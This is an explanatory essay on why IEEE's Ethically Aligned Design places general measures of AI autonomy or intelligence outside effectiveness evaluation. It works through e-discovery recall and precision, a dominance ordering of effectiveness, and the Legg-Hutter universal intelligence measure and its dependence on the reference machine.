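# Measuring an AI System's General Autonomy or General Intelligence, and Why Such Measures Fall Outside Effectiveness Evaluation

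## What counts as evidence that an AI system is effective?

An effectiveness evaluation tests whether an AI system does the job people use it for. A law firm buying software to search a client's email wants to know how many of the important messages it will find, and a hospital buying software to read scans wants to know how many tumours it will miss. Researchers have also proposed scores that are not tied to any one job, for how intelligent a system is in general and how much it can do without human help. A buyer or regulator who has both kinds of measurement may mistake a high general score for evidence that the system will do the job at hand.

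The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the world's largest technical professional organisation, published the first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* in 2019. A short passage in it distinguishes an AI system's effectiveness from its general autonomy or intelligence. Thousands of experts worked on the document over three years, according to Tech Monitor, and their views are not necessarily IEEE's official policy. The fourth of its eight general principles requires the people who build and run AI systems to provide evidence that the systems are effective and fit for purpose. The chapter on law, written by a separate committee, describes what that evidence would have to look like.

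IEEE's committee worried that courts and police forces were already using AI, often without knowing how well it worked. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a trial court's use of a risk-assessment algorithm in sentencing, although neither the trial court nor the defendant knew how the algorithm reached its result. People board aeroplanes and take medicines because they trust that both meet standards of safety and effectiveness, and the committee wanted trust in AI to have the same basis. It wanted legal systems to adopt an AI tool only on sound empirical evidence that the tool is fit for its intended purpose. The committee also asked for competent operators, clear lines of responsibility and access to information about the system, but it thought that a well-established measure of effectiveness could sometimes justify much of that trust by itself.

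### The target problem and the side effects

The committee defined effectiveness more broadly than accuracy. A system is effective if it solves its target problem in the real world and remains practicable when its side effects are considered. For example, an effective herbicide must kill weeds without harming other plants, the person who sprays it or the wider environment. For an AI system used in a court, the side effects to look for include breaches of the law, loss of privacy and unfair treatment.

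A system's *target purpose* is the problem that people use it to solve in a given deployment. Its *collateral effects* are the consequences of how it pursues that purpose, apart from success at the task. Which collateral effects matter depends on the use. For example, a false positive wastes a little reading time when a program wrongly marks an email as relevant to a lawsuit, but it may deprive a defendant of years of liberty when a program wrongly marks that person as dangerous. Of these two cases, the committee expected acute ethical trouble only in the defendant's.

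Software engineers distinguish verification, which shows that a program meets a narrowly defined requirement, from validation, which shows that it serves its real-world use. IEEE's committee meant validation when it wrote of effectiveness. For example, if a specification requires a lawyers' search tool to process a million emails overnight, timing it is enough to verify that it does. Validation tests whether the lawyers get the evidence they need, and a tool that is fast enough can easily fail that test.

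Validation may also have to cover the people who operate the system. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation, used Amazon's face-recognition service, Rekognition, to compare photographs of every member of the US Congress with 25,000 police booking photographs. The service wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the similarity threshold, the score above which the service reports a match, at 80%, whereas Amazon recommended 99% or more for uses such as policing. The committee concluded that a police force running the service as the ACLU did would, in most cases, be using it incompetently, but also that Amazon had not made its guidance prominent enough. The software was the same at either threshold, so an error rate for Rekognition means little without a statement of how the operator will run it.

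### Testing one system or comparing several

Evidence of effectiveness usually comes from one of two exercises. In a single-system validation, evaluators independently sample and review the results of a task that a system has already carried out on a particular set of data. In a comparative evaluation, several systems attempt the same task on the same test data, and evaluators score each of them. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems in this way. Lawyers can use validation to check whether a system worked in the case at hand, and a good benchmark to learn before a case begins whether such a system can work under realistic conditions.

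That holds only if the benchmark task resembles the real one, and many AI benchmarks fall short. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) gives several reasons. Benchmarks usually score fixed outputs, so they leave out how users interact with a system and how its data change over time. They also rely on proxies, such as the bar exam for legal reasoning. Some models have trained on the test questions, which inflates their scores. On older benchmarks, many models score near the maximum, so the results no longer distinguish them.

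Some buyers cannot run their own tests either. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that nearly signed a licence forbidding any "test or review" of the AI product. By contrast, a 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how US federal agencies carry out the president's policies, requires those agencies to test high-impact AI before deployment in a way that reflects real-world conditions. They must also write an impact assessment that states the system's intended purpose and expected benefit.

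Both exercises normally produce a number. IEEE's committee wanted people without technical training to be able to understand that number, as they can a car's safety rating, even if engineers need a more detailed measure. It also wanted sound sampling, test data that resemble the data the system will process in use, and qualitative review alongside the numbers, partly because people can game a numerical target.

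The results should also be open to scrutiny. In *Winfield v. City of New York* (2017), one party had validated its AI-assisted document review, and the other challenged the review's accuracy. The judge inspected the validation results privately and said they supported the review, but the challenger never saw them. The committee objected that confidence comes only from examining the metrics and the procedures behind them, and that disclosing a few sampling figures would have revealed nothing confidential.

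### Recall and precision in legal search

The committee's model case is e-discovery, the search of large electronic collections for material relevant to a lawsuit or an investigation. Lawyers used to do this by reading page by page. From the 1990s, the growth of email made that too expensive, and by 2008 software could do most of the work. Few lawyers used it, because they doubted it was effective and so doubted they could defend it in court.

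Two metrics gave them something to defend:

- Recall is the number of relevant documents retrieved, divided by the number of relevant documents in the collection.
- Precision is the number of relevant documents retrieved, divided by the number of all documents retrieved.

In two examples from IEEE, a review that finds 700 of a collection's 1,000 relevant documents has 70% recall, and a review that retrieves one irrelevant document for every two relevant ones has 67% precision. A review of that collection with both scores would retrieve 1,050 documents, 350 of them irrelevant. Either metric is easy to raise at the expense of the other. A program that returned the whole collection would have perfect recall but save no reading, and a program that returned a single relevant document would have perfect precision but miss all the other relevant documents.

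Precision is simple to check, since a lawyer can read what the program returned. Recall is harder, because it depends on how many relevant documents the program missed, which nobody knows. Evaluators can estimate that number by sampling the documents the program rejected. Suppose the collection holds 100,000 documents and the program rejected 98,950 of them. Lawyers read 1,000 of the rejected documents at random and find three relevant ones. That rate suggests the program missed about 297 relevant documents, which gives a recall of about 70%. Because three is a small count, the true recall could be anywhere from roughly 45% to 92% at 95% confidence, and narrowing that range requires reading many more documents.

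The committee left the required score to the courts partly because of the cost of that reading. A securities fraud claim that affects thousands of people may justify the expense of demonstrating a very high score, but a small dispute may not. Judges also have to interpret the statistics correctly. In a 2013 case about hip implants made by Biomet, a judge concluded that a search had left behind "a comparatively modest number" of relevant documents. The committee interpreted the figures as showing a substantial number.

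The evidence that persuaded the courts came from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement laboratory. TREC had a Legal Track from 2006 to 2011. *Overview of the TREC 2010 Legal Track* (Cormack, Grossman et al., 2010) describes it as an evaluation of search technology for litigation and regulatory settings. Each year research teams registered and ran their experiments on shared test collections. TREC intended later teams to reuse the collections and compare their own systems with the baseline results. Both companies and universities took part. Of the eleven teams that entered the 2009 interactive task, eight were commercial. Some systems scored 80% on both recall and precision.

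Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, who helped write the 2010 overview, published a follow-up study in 2011. They found that two automated systems had "conclusively" outperformed human reviewers. The systems used different methods, but scientifically trained experts had designed, operated and measured both. The result is therefore good evidence about how such software performs when experts run it, but much weaker evidence about how it performs in an ordinary law office.

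In February 2012, Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck drew on the study when he approved the use of AI in discovery in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. Lawyers now call this practice technology-assisted review, and it has since become a multi-billion-dollar industry. The *ICAIL 2025 Tutorial* (2025), prepared for a conference on AI and law, describes it as the largest and best-established application of AI in the law when its use in internal investigations and public-records requests is included. Some technology-assisted review workflows now include large language models.

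Anyone can calculate recall and precision for any search, but each score applies only to a particular task. The people who deploy the system decide what counts as relevant to their inquiry, so the same program searching the same emails for a different lawsuit would get a different score.

### Sentencing, where no measure has general support

An AI system can have a clear purpose even when people haven't agreed on how to measure whether it achieves that purpose. For example, courts use risk-assessment tools to help judges decide on sentences, but in 2019 IEEE's committee reported that researchers had not agreed on how to measure whether those tools are effective.

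Part of the difficulty is missing data. If a court releases someone who then commits a crime, the records will often show it, but if the court keeps that person in prison, nobody can observe what they would have done outside. Evaluators can therefore count many of the dangerous people whom a tool wrongly rated as safe, but they have no direct way to count the harmless people who stayed in prison because the tool wrongly rated them as dangerous.

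Fairness is a further problem, because ideas of what is fair differ between regions and change over time. A tool built to reproduce a notion of fairness would have to match what a society accepts as legitimate and keep up as that changes. The committee thought no system had consistently done either, and urged great caution about relying on AI in sentencing and predictive policing.

Sentencing tools have a target purpose, but there is no agreed way to measure how far they achieve it. The committee still did not place them outside effectiveness evaluation.

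### Measures of a system as such

Many people fear that AI systems will one day go beyond their intended purposes and overwhelm the people who made and used them. The committee observed that someone with this fear might want "general measures of the autonomy of a system", or of its capacity for artificial general intelligence. Such measures might be useful, but the committee considered them "beyond the scope of evaluations of effectiveness" because effectiveness is "always tied to a target purpose", even when the evaluation includes collateral effects.

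The passage defines neither autonomy nor *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). AGI usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability, though definitions differ. *A Glossary for Discussion of Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Jordan, Day and Ingram, 2017), written for the same IEEE initiative, quotes a US government report that contrasts narrow and general AI. Narrow AI performs individual tasks in well-defined domains, such as translation or speech recognition, while general AI would have the flexibility and versatility of human intelligence across many domains. *Generality* is this breadth, as distinct from skill at any one task, so a chess program that beats every human player has great skill but almost no generality.

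Autonomy has even more meanings. According to Jordan and colleagues, in ordinary language it means the ability of a person or artefact to govern itself, which includes forming goals and carrying out plans. They also collect several narrower senses from computer science. A program is autonomous with respect to its user if it can choose an action without the user's intervention, and autonomous with respect to a norm if it can violate that norm. A program could meet one of these definitions and fail the other.

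The distinction between permitted autonomy and autonomous capability matters more for measurement. *Permitted autonomy* is how much people allow a system to do without their involvement in a given deployment. *Autonomous capability* is how much the system can do without help, regardless of what people allow. A powerful model whose operator must approve every action has little permitted autonomy but may have a great deal of autonomous capability. The committee's worry about systems that overwhelm their users suggests that it meant autonomous capability, though it did not say so.

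An earlier draft of the document came closer to describing a general measure. In its chapter on AGI safety, IEEE's contributors treated an AI system as more capable when it can optimise more complex objectives, with greater autonomy, across a wider variety of domains. They warned that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as this capability grows. These are things one might measure, but the contributors gave no units or test for them. Because of timing, the chapter was not in the 2019 edition, which excluded general measures from effectiveness.

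The Law committee's few sentences contain three separate claims:

1. General measures of autonomy or AGI could be useful. The committee hinted at one use, keeping watch for systems that exceed their intended purpose, and did not develop it.
2. It may be impossible to define them. The committee wrote only "assuming they could be defined", which is a doubt and not an argument.
3. They fall outside effectiveness evaluation in any case. This claim rests on what effectiveness means, and the quality of the measures has no bearing on it.

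A precise and reliable test of general intelligence would remove the doubt about definition, but it would still fall outside effectiveness evaluation because it would not be tied to a problem that anyone had deployed the system to solve. This exclusion would be open to question only if a supposedly general measure turned out to have a target purpose built into it, or if people began to deploy systems whose purpose was itself general.

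## Why must a measure of effectiveness name a purpose?

IEEE's committee gave its reason for excluding general measures in a single sentence. In full, the argument has three steps:

1. Effectiveness is a relation between a system, a purpose and the conditions in which people use the system.
2. A general measure describes the system and leaves the purpose out.
3. A general measure therefore cannot be a measure of effectiveness.

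The committee defines effectiveness as a relation between a system and a purpose, so asking how effective a system is without naming a purpose is like asking how far away Paris is without saying from where. If a general measure means a score that refers to no particular use, it leaves out the purpose by definition. That definition doesn't settle whether a particular test of intelligence or autonomy is general, because its designers had to choose tasks, and their choice may favour some uses over others.

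Even if the argument is sound, a general score might still be a good stand-in for effectiveness, as mass is for weight. An object's weight depends on which planet it is on, while its mass does not, but the more massive of two objects is heavier on any given planet, so ranking objects by mass also ranks them by weight. If AI systems were like this, a general score would rank them correctly for every purpose, and a buyer could ignore the committee's distinction. The distinction matters in practice only if changing the purpose can change which system is better, and whether it can is an empirical question.

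### How a change of purpose reverses a ranking

Suppose a law firm can choose between two programs to search a collection of 100,000 documents, 1,000 of which are relevant to a case. System A has 95% recall and 40% precision, so it finds 950 of the relevant documents but also returns 1,425 irrelevant ones that the lawyers must read. System B has 70% recall and 95% precision, so it finds only 700 of the relevant documents but returns only about 37 irrelevant ones.

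A finds 950 relevant documents, which are 40% of the 2,375 it retrieves, so the other 1,425 are irrelevant. B finds 700 relevant documents among the roughly 737 it retrieves, so about 37 are irrelevant.

Assume that reading an irrelevant document costs the firm $4. The average cost of missing a relevant one depends on why the firm is searching. It might be $200 in an investigation of a large fraud, where missing an email could leave a participant undetected, and $10 in a small contract dispute, where many of the emails repeat one another.

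| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents missed | 50 | 300 |
| Irrelevant documents retrieved | 1,425 | 37 |
| Cost of errors in the fraud investigation | $15,700 | $60,148 |
| Cost of errors in the contract dispute | $6,200 | $3,148 |

A is much better for the fraud investigation, and B is better for the contract dispute. The exact prices have little effect on this ranking. If a missed document costs *m* and an irrelevant one costs *s*, A's errors cost 50*m* + 1,425*s* and B's cost 300*m* + 37*s*, so A's errors cost less whenever *m* is more than about 5.6 times *s*. In the fraud investigation *m* is 50 times *s*, and in the contract dispute it is 2.5 times *s*.

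Researchers often combine recall and precision into a single score called F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. A has an F1 of 0.56 and B has 0.81, so a fraud investigator who relied on F1 would choose B, even though its errors cost nearly four times as much as A's. A weighted version called F2 treats recall as twice as important as precision, and on that score A is slightly ahead, by 0.745 to 0.739. Choosing between F1 and F2 requires deciding how much a missed document matters, and that depends on what the search is for.

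The conditions of use can also reverse the ranking. Suppose the fraud investigators move on to another collection of 100,000 documents, in which only 100 are relevant, and both programs make errors at the same rates as before. A misses 5 relevant documents and retrieves about 1,438 irrelevant ones, so its precision falls to 6%. B misses 30 and retrieves about 37 irrelevant ones. At the same prices, A's errors now cost about $6,750 and B's about $6,150. The investigators have the same purpose and the same software, but B is now the better choice, because A finds only 25 more relevant documents than B and gives the investigators about 1,400 more irrelevant ones to read.

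AI systems are therefore not always like masses and weights. The example is invented, so a buyer cannot use it to estimate how often real systems swap ranks, but it shows that two ordinary error rates are enough to cause a swap.

### How other fields define effectiveness and validity

People who evaluate office software, medical devices and school examinations also define success relative to a use. *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines effectiveness as the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals". Accuracy and completeness roughly correspond to precision and recall, and evaluators can't measure either one until the goal is specified.

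The same standard treats effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction as components of usability. Usability is an outcome that depends on the users, their goals, their other resources and where they are working. The standard states that usability "is not an attribute of a product", and a product's features can contribute to it in one setting but not in another.

ISO's standards for quality management use a broader definition. ERA's *Effectiveness*, a glossary entry from the European Union's railway agency, records that the 2015 edition of ISO 9000 defined effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. The definition does not use the word "purpose", but someone must plan a result before anyone can check whether the organisation achieved it.

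That edition also defined validation, the kind of evidence that IEEE's committee wanted. Electropedia's *validation* (2024), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, adopts the definition. Validation uses objective evidence to confirm that a product meets the requirements for "a specific intended use or application". ISO's *Quality management* (2026) has since replaced the 2015 edition.

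A product with more than one intended use may need more than one validation, as Electropedia (2015) noted in an earlier version of the entry. JCGM's *validation*, from the international vocabulary of measurement, gives the example of a procedure that laboratories ordinarily use to measure the concentration of nitrogen in water and may also validate for measuring nitrogen in human serum.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a medical device's effectiveness against its intended use. FDA's *§ 860.7* (2012) requires valid scientific evidence that a device will give "clinically significant results" in a significant portion of the target population when used "for its intended uses and conditions of use", with adequate directions and warnings. The FDA also considers who will use the device and counts conditions of use that the manufacturer only suggests in advertising. The rule dates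 from 1978, and the current text of FDA's *Medical Device Classification Procedures* contains the same definition.

These bodies disagree about whether effectiveness includes harm. IEEE's committee included collateral effects in effectiveness. The FDA assesses safety separately, by asking whether a device's probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks, and ISO lists the avoidance of harm as an outcome of use alongside usability. But the FDA's safety test also refers to the device's intended uses, so assessing harm separately does not remove the need to name a purpose.

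Educational and psychological testing is the closest parallel to AI evaluation, because psychologists try to measure general ability. Their professional standards accept that a test can be designed to measure general cognitive ability. But under those standards, validity is a property of an interpretation of the scores for a particular use, and it is a mistake to call a test valid without naming the use. For example, a school might give a mathematics test to decide which pupils should take an advanced course. Evidence that high scorers do well on the course supports that use, but it does not show that the school can use the same scores to evaluate its teachers.

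Some measurement theorists object that this conflates what a score means with whether anyone should use it for a given purpose. If they are right, a test of general intelligence could have good *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure, even if nobody had a use for the scores. That would help to defend general measures of AI as measures of something real, but they still would not be measures of effectiveness, because a buyer would need evidence that systems with high scores do the job well.

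Agreement among definitions is weak evidence by itself, because each body was free to choose its own words and the electrotechnical dictionary took its wording from ISO. How people apply the definitions is better evidence. Validating a nitrogen test again for serum would waste a laboratory's time if good performance in one use guaranteed good performance in another.

### Ranking systems for every purpose at once

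Systems A and B changed places in the ranking because each made fewer errors of one kind. Now suppose the law firm finds a third program, C, with 95% recall and 97% precision. In the original collection, C misses 50 relevant documents, the same number as A, and retrieves 29 irrelevant ones, fewer than B. As long as both kinds of error matter, C is better than A and B however the firm weighs the two errors, so the firm can choose C without saying what the search is for.

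An AI safety researcher has proposed a definition of effectiveness that extends this idea to everything a person might do. System X is at least as effective as system Y if a person with X can do everything they could do with Y, in the same time or less. X is strictly more effective if the person can also do at least one thing faster. The researcher wanted to capture how useful a system is to its owner, and a system that can achieve many goals is not much use to an owner who cannot get it to pursue theirs.

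Let *t*(X, *g*) be the time the person needs to do task *g* with X, or infinity if they cannot do it. X is at least as effective as Y if *t*(X, *g*) ≤ *t*(Y, *g*) for every task *g*. This is a *dominance ordering*, which ranks one option above another only if the first is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one.

The ordering is a counterexample to the claim that every comparison of effectiveness must name a purpose, because its definition covers all purposes. Whatever the owner wants to do, X lets them do it at least as fast as Y would. A buyer who knew that one system dominated another in this sense could compare them without asking what the system was for.

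However, the ordering leaves many pairs of systems unranked. If Y is faster on even one task, X does not dominate Y, however much better X is at everything else. A is better for finding almost all the relevant documents and B is better for finding a few hundred with little wasted reading, so neither dominates the other. In the researcher's more extreme example with 100 tasks, X helps only with task 1 and Y helps only with task 2, so neither is more effective than the other.

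Dominance also becomes less likely as the number of tasks grows. Suppose two systems are equally likely to be the faster one on any task, and results on different tasks are independent. The probability that one of them is faster on all *n* tasks is 2 × (1/2)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 50% for two tasks but only about 0.2% for ten. If a system that is good at one task tends to be good at others, dominance will be more common than this, so the usefulness of the ordering depends on how strongly abilities are correlated.

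A general score, by contrast, ranks every pair of systems, allowing ties. Some general scores, such as a weighted average of performance across all tasks, never rank a system above one that dominates it. But the average also has to rank pairs like A and B, and that ranking depends on the weights. Whoever sets the weights decides which tasks matter most, which amounts to choosing a purpose or a mixture of purposes.

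A buyer also cannot tell from dominance whether a system is good enough. A hospital might know that one program for reading scans dominates another without knowing how many tumours the better program misses, and both might be too unreliable to use. To find out, the hospital would have to test the better program on the scans it needs to read.

The ordering also depends on the conditions of use. It compares what the same person can do with each system, so the result may depend on who that person is. A specialist may accomplish a great deal with a system that a layperson cannot use at all. The researcher acknowledged this problem but had no solution.

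The definition also depends only on time, so a system that did everything faster while leaking its owner's private data would count as more effective. One could fix this by treating "search the emails" and "search the emails without leaking them" as separate tasks. But each added requirement gives the slower system another chance to win on some task, and if it does, the faster system no longer dominates.

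A tool's effectiveness also depends on what other tools people have. In 2012, someone with the image-recognition program AlexNet could classify a very large set of images more accurately than someone without it. Free tools now do the job much better, so AlexNet no longer gives anyone an advantage, and its effectiveness has fallen to nothing even though the program has not changed.

The researcher responded by fixing a reference year. X is at least as "2020-effective" as Y if a person with X can do everything that the same person could do with Y and the other technology available in 2020. By 2030, many systems may be extremely effective by 2020 standards but offer little advantage over the other tools available then.

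Which baseline to use depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The researcher thought a baseline from a fixed year was more useful for studying what might go wrong with highly effective systems, since a system can be dangerous even if everyone has one like it. To predict which systems people will adopt, it is better to compare each system with whatever else is available at the time. Clinical researchers face a similar choice. The FDA recognises studies that compare a device with no treatment, a placebo, an existing therapy or the records of earlier patients, and a device that works better than no treatment may still work worse than the existing therapy.

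Dominance is harder to test than to define. The researcher suggested giving people different AI systems and asking them to complete a set of tasks in a limited time, but considered the definition unsuitable for actual measurement. No test can include everything a person might want to do. If X is faster on all 100 tasks in a test, it dominates on those 100, but it could still be slower on an untested task, and one such task is enough to show that it doesn't dominate overall. The result applies more widely only if performance on the tested tasks predicts performance on the rest. Otherwise, the ranking holds only for the purposes that the test's designer chose when selecting the tasks.

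## Can general intelligence be defined mathematically, without choosing tasks?

A test designer might try to avoid choosing purposes by including every task that a computer can set and weighting each one by a fixed mathematical rule. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed such a measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) because they wanted a single scale for people, animals and machines. After reviewing many earlier definitions, they settled on an informal one, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into an equation.

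### The formula

In this theory an *agent* is anything that chooses actions, and its *environment* is whatever responds to them. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing. The agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the agent should always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, an agent that learns from earlier tosses can do better. Chess fits the same scheme, with a reward for winning.

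Universal intelligence adds up an agent's rewards across environments:

Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ* ∈ *E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

- *π* is the agent, and *μ* is one environment.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe, including ones that behave randomly, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment *μ*. It lies between 0 and 1.
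- *K*(*μ*) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of description halves it.
- Σ means that we add up the results for every environment in *E*. The total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so strings with more pattern have lower complexity. A string of a trillion zeros is simple, because a short program can print it with a loop. A trillion random digits are complex, because any program that prints them must contain roughly as much information as the digits themselves. The exact length depends on the programming language, which the theory replaces with a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program.

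The formula needs unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments, and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter wanted agents that prefer simple explanations to earn more reward on average.

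Each environment sets its own goal by determining what earns a reward, so a high score requires an agent to pursue many different goals. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards would score higher. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed, gives the simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

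Nobody can calculate these scores exactly. Finding the shortest program for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can tell whether a running program will ever finish. Legg and Hutter accepted this and compared their definition with the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which is precise even though no finite set of tests can confirm that a sequence is random. The comparison is fair, since a quantity that can't be computed can still be approximated. But even an exact score would depend on the choice of reference machine.

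### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

Any reference machine can run another's programs with a translator, so switching machines lengthens the shortest description of an environment by at most the length of the translator. This limit is the same for all environments, but because each bit halves an environment's weight, switching machines can still multiply or divide the weight by a large factor.

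Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, illustrated the effect with two programming languages. A reference machine like Lisp, which is built around lists, gives more weight to environments that lists describe compactly. One like Prolog, which is built around logical rules, gives more weight to environments with a logical structure.

Suppose the only environments are a list-sorting game, a maze and a logic puzzle. Agent A is good at sorting and agent B is good at logic. The description lengths here are much shorter than real ones, to keep the arithmetic simple.

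| | Sorting game | Maze | Logic puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward of agent A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Expected reward of agent B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Description length on the list machine | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |
| Description length on the logic machine | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |

On the list machine, the weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. A's score is 0.9/4 + 0.4/8 + 0.2/16, or about 0.29, and B's is 0.3/4 + 0.6/8 + 0.8/16, or 0.20. On the logic machine, the first and last weights are swapped, so A's score falls to about 0.16 and B's rises to about 0.29. B is now more intelligent by this measure, although both agents behave as they did before.

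No description in the example changed in length by more than two bits. In general, if switching machines changes the length of every description by at most *c* bits, it can raise or lower each weight by a factor of up to 2<sup>*c*</sup>. A is therefore guaranteed to stay ahead of B only if A's original score is more than 2<sup>2*c*</sup> times B's. For two bits, that means more than 16 times B's score, and for ten bits, more than about a million times.

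### How far the choice of machine determines the score

*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) proves that a badly chosen machine can reduce the whole measure to a single environment. For chess, his method would use a machine on which the one-bit program "1" describes chess and every other useful program must start with a long run of zeros. Chess then has a weight of one half, and enough zeros make the combined weight of all other environments arbitrarily small, so every agent's score is almost exactly half its expected reward at chess. Deep Blue, which Legg and Hutter give as an example of a system with very little general intelligence, would score close to the maximum on this machine.

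Hutter later published stronger results with Jan Leike in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They showed that for any version of AIXI there is a reference machine on which AIXI scores almost 0 while other agents score almost 1. In their proof, the machine gives nearly all the weight to one environment, where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward. They also showed that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, comes close to the top score on some reference machine. They concluded that the score is "entirely subjective".

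Applying the dominance ordering from the previous section to all computable environments doesn't remove the need for weights, because Leike and Hutter proved that no agent would dominate any other. Suppose two agents behave identically up to some point and then choose different actions. Some computable environment leads them to that point, and from then on rewards the first agent's choice and gives the second agent nothing. Another computable environment does the same with the rewards swapped.

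Combining this with Hibbard's construction shows that any two deterministic agents that ever act differently in the same situation can be ranked in either order, depending on the reference machine. One machine can give nearly all its weight to an environment that favours the first agent, and another can do the same for the second. Including every environment is therefore not enough to produce a ranking, because the order depends on the weights.

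Legg and Hutter had anticipated part of the problem. They suggested allowing only simple reference machines, which would rule out Hibbard's chess machine because it needs the rules of chess built in. They expected switching between simple machines to have little effect on the scores of highly intelligent agents. The restriction is reasonable, but someone still has to decide which machines are simple. One could require a short translator between a candidate machine and some standard machine, but as Leike and Hutter pointed out, that only moves the choice to the standard machine. They also described Markus Müller's attempt to find a natural machine by working out how easily machines can simulate one another. Müller looked for a stable probability distribution over machines and found that none exists.

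Another defence is to let agents train on sample environments before the test. Legg and Veness argued that a very powerful agent such as AIXI would then score highly on any machine. Training would help against Leike and Hutter's traps, which work because an agent cannot recover from its first mistake and learn from it. But training also shows the agent which environments carry the most weight. It may make the choice of machine unimportant for an ideal agent that can adapt to any weights, though Legg and Veness accepted that the choice still matters for the more limited agents that people can build.

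### A version that computers can run

To find out whether the choice of machine causes problems in practice, Legg and Veness built a test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. It uses a programming language with eight instructions, plus one they added that produces random symbols. They generated programs by drawing instructions at random and treated each program as an environment. Short programs turn up more often in such a draw, so simple environments get more weight without anyone having to calculate Kolmogorov complexity. They discarded programs that took too long to respond and ran each of the others twice, the second time with gains and losses reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

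They tested six kinds of agent, using 10,000 sampled programs per test for all but the slowest. With 100,000 turns in each environment, the agents finished in the order that the researchers expected, from lowest to highest:

1. Random chooses its actions at random.
2. Freq tracks the average reward from each action but ignores what it observes.
3. Q(0) learns how valuable each action is in each situation.
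4. Q(λ) is a more general version of Q(0) that also gives credit to earlier actions.
5. HLQ(λ) is similar but adjusts its own learning rate.
6. MC-AIXI approximates AIXI by learning a model of the environment and using it to plan ahead.

The agents' ranking stayed the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols the machine could use or the order in which it reported observations and rewards. This is encouraging evidence that a simple machine can give sensible results, but these were small changes to a single machine, and they acknowledged that they had only one data point. The agents were also fairly easy to rank, because most of them refine a simpler one on the list. Specialists like the sorting and logic agents in the example above would be a harder test, because their ranking is the most likely to change with the machine.

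The length of the test affected the ranking. MC-AIXI ranked first after 100,000 turns but not in shorter runs, apparently because its complex model takes longer to learn. Someone who needs a system to adapt quickly would therefore want a different test from someone who can wait. In Legg and Hutter's original formula, this choice is implicit in the limit on total reward, which forces the rewards in every environment to shrink over time.

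Scores from abstract environments may also have little to do with what people consider intelligent. Legg and Veness describe an experiment by other researchers in which people did no better than a simple learning program at earning rewards in small, randomly generated environments. Legg and Veness suspected that the random patterns suited an algorithm better than a person. They thought any more complex reference machine should resemble the real world, so that each challenge is weighted by how likely an agent is to meet it. That would make the scores more useful, but the designer would have to decide what the real world contains and how often each kind of problem comes up.

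### Why equal weights do not work

Counting every problem equally does not remove the difficulty of choosing weights. It is impossible for an infinite set of environments, and for a finite set it gives a useless measure of intelligence. Wolpert and Macready, in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, showed that all methods of searching for the best solution perform exactly the same on average over all possible problems. If one method beats another on some problems, the other must win on a matching set of problems. They developed the result in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997).

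A small example shows why a similar result holds for learning. Suppose a program has studied the answers to some yes-or-no questions and must predict the answers to three new ones. There are eight possible sets of new answers. Whatever the program predicts for a question, it is right in four of the eight sets, so on average it gets one and a half questions right. A program that ignores the earlier answers has the same average. If all eight sets are equally likely whatever the earlier answers were, they contain no information about the new ones.

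Hibbard proved a version of the no-free-lunch theorem for intelligence measures. He considered environments with a finite number of states that never return to a state they have left, and gave equal weight to all environments with the same number of states. Every agent, whether a person, Deep Blue or a program that acts at random, then gets the same score, which is the average of the possible rewards.

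Some critics concluded from the theorem that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter correctly replied that the theorem doesn't apply to their formula, because they do not give all environments equal weight. But this makes their measure depend heavily on the weights. An unweighted average over all problems cannot distinguish between agents, so any measure that does must give some problems more weight than others.

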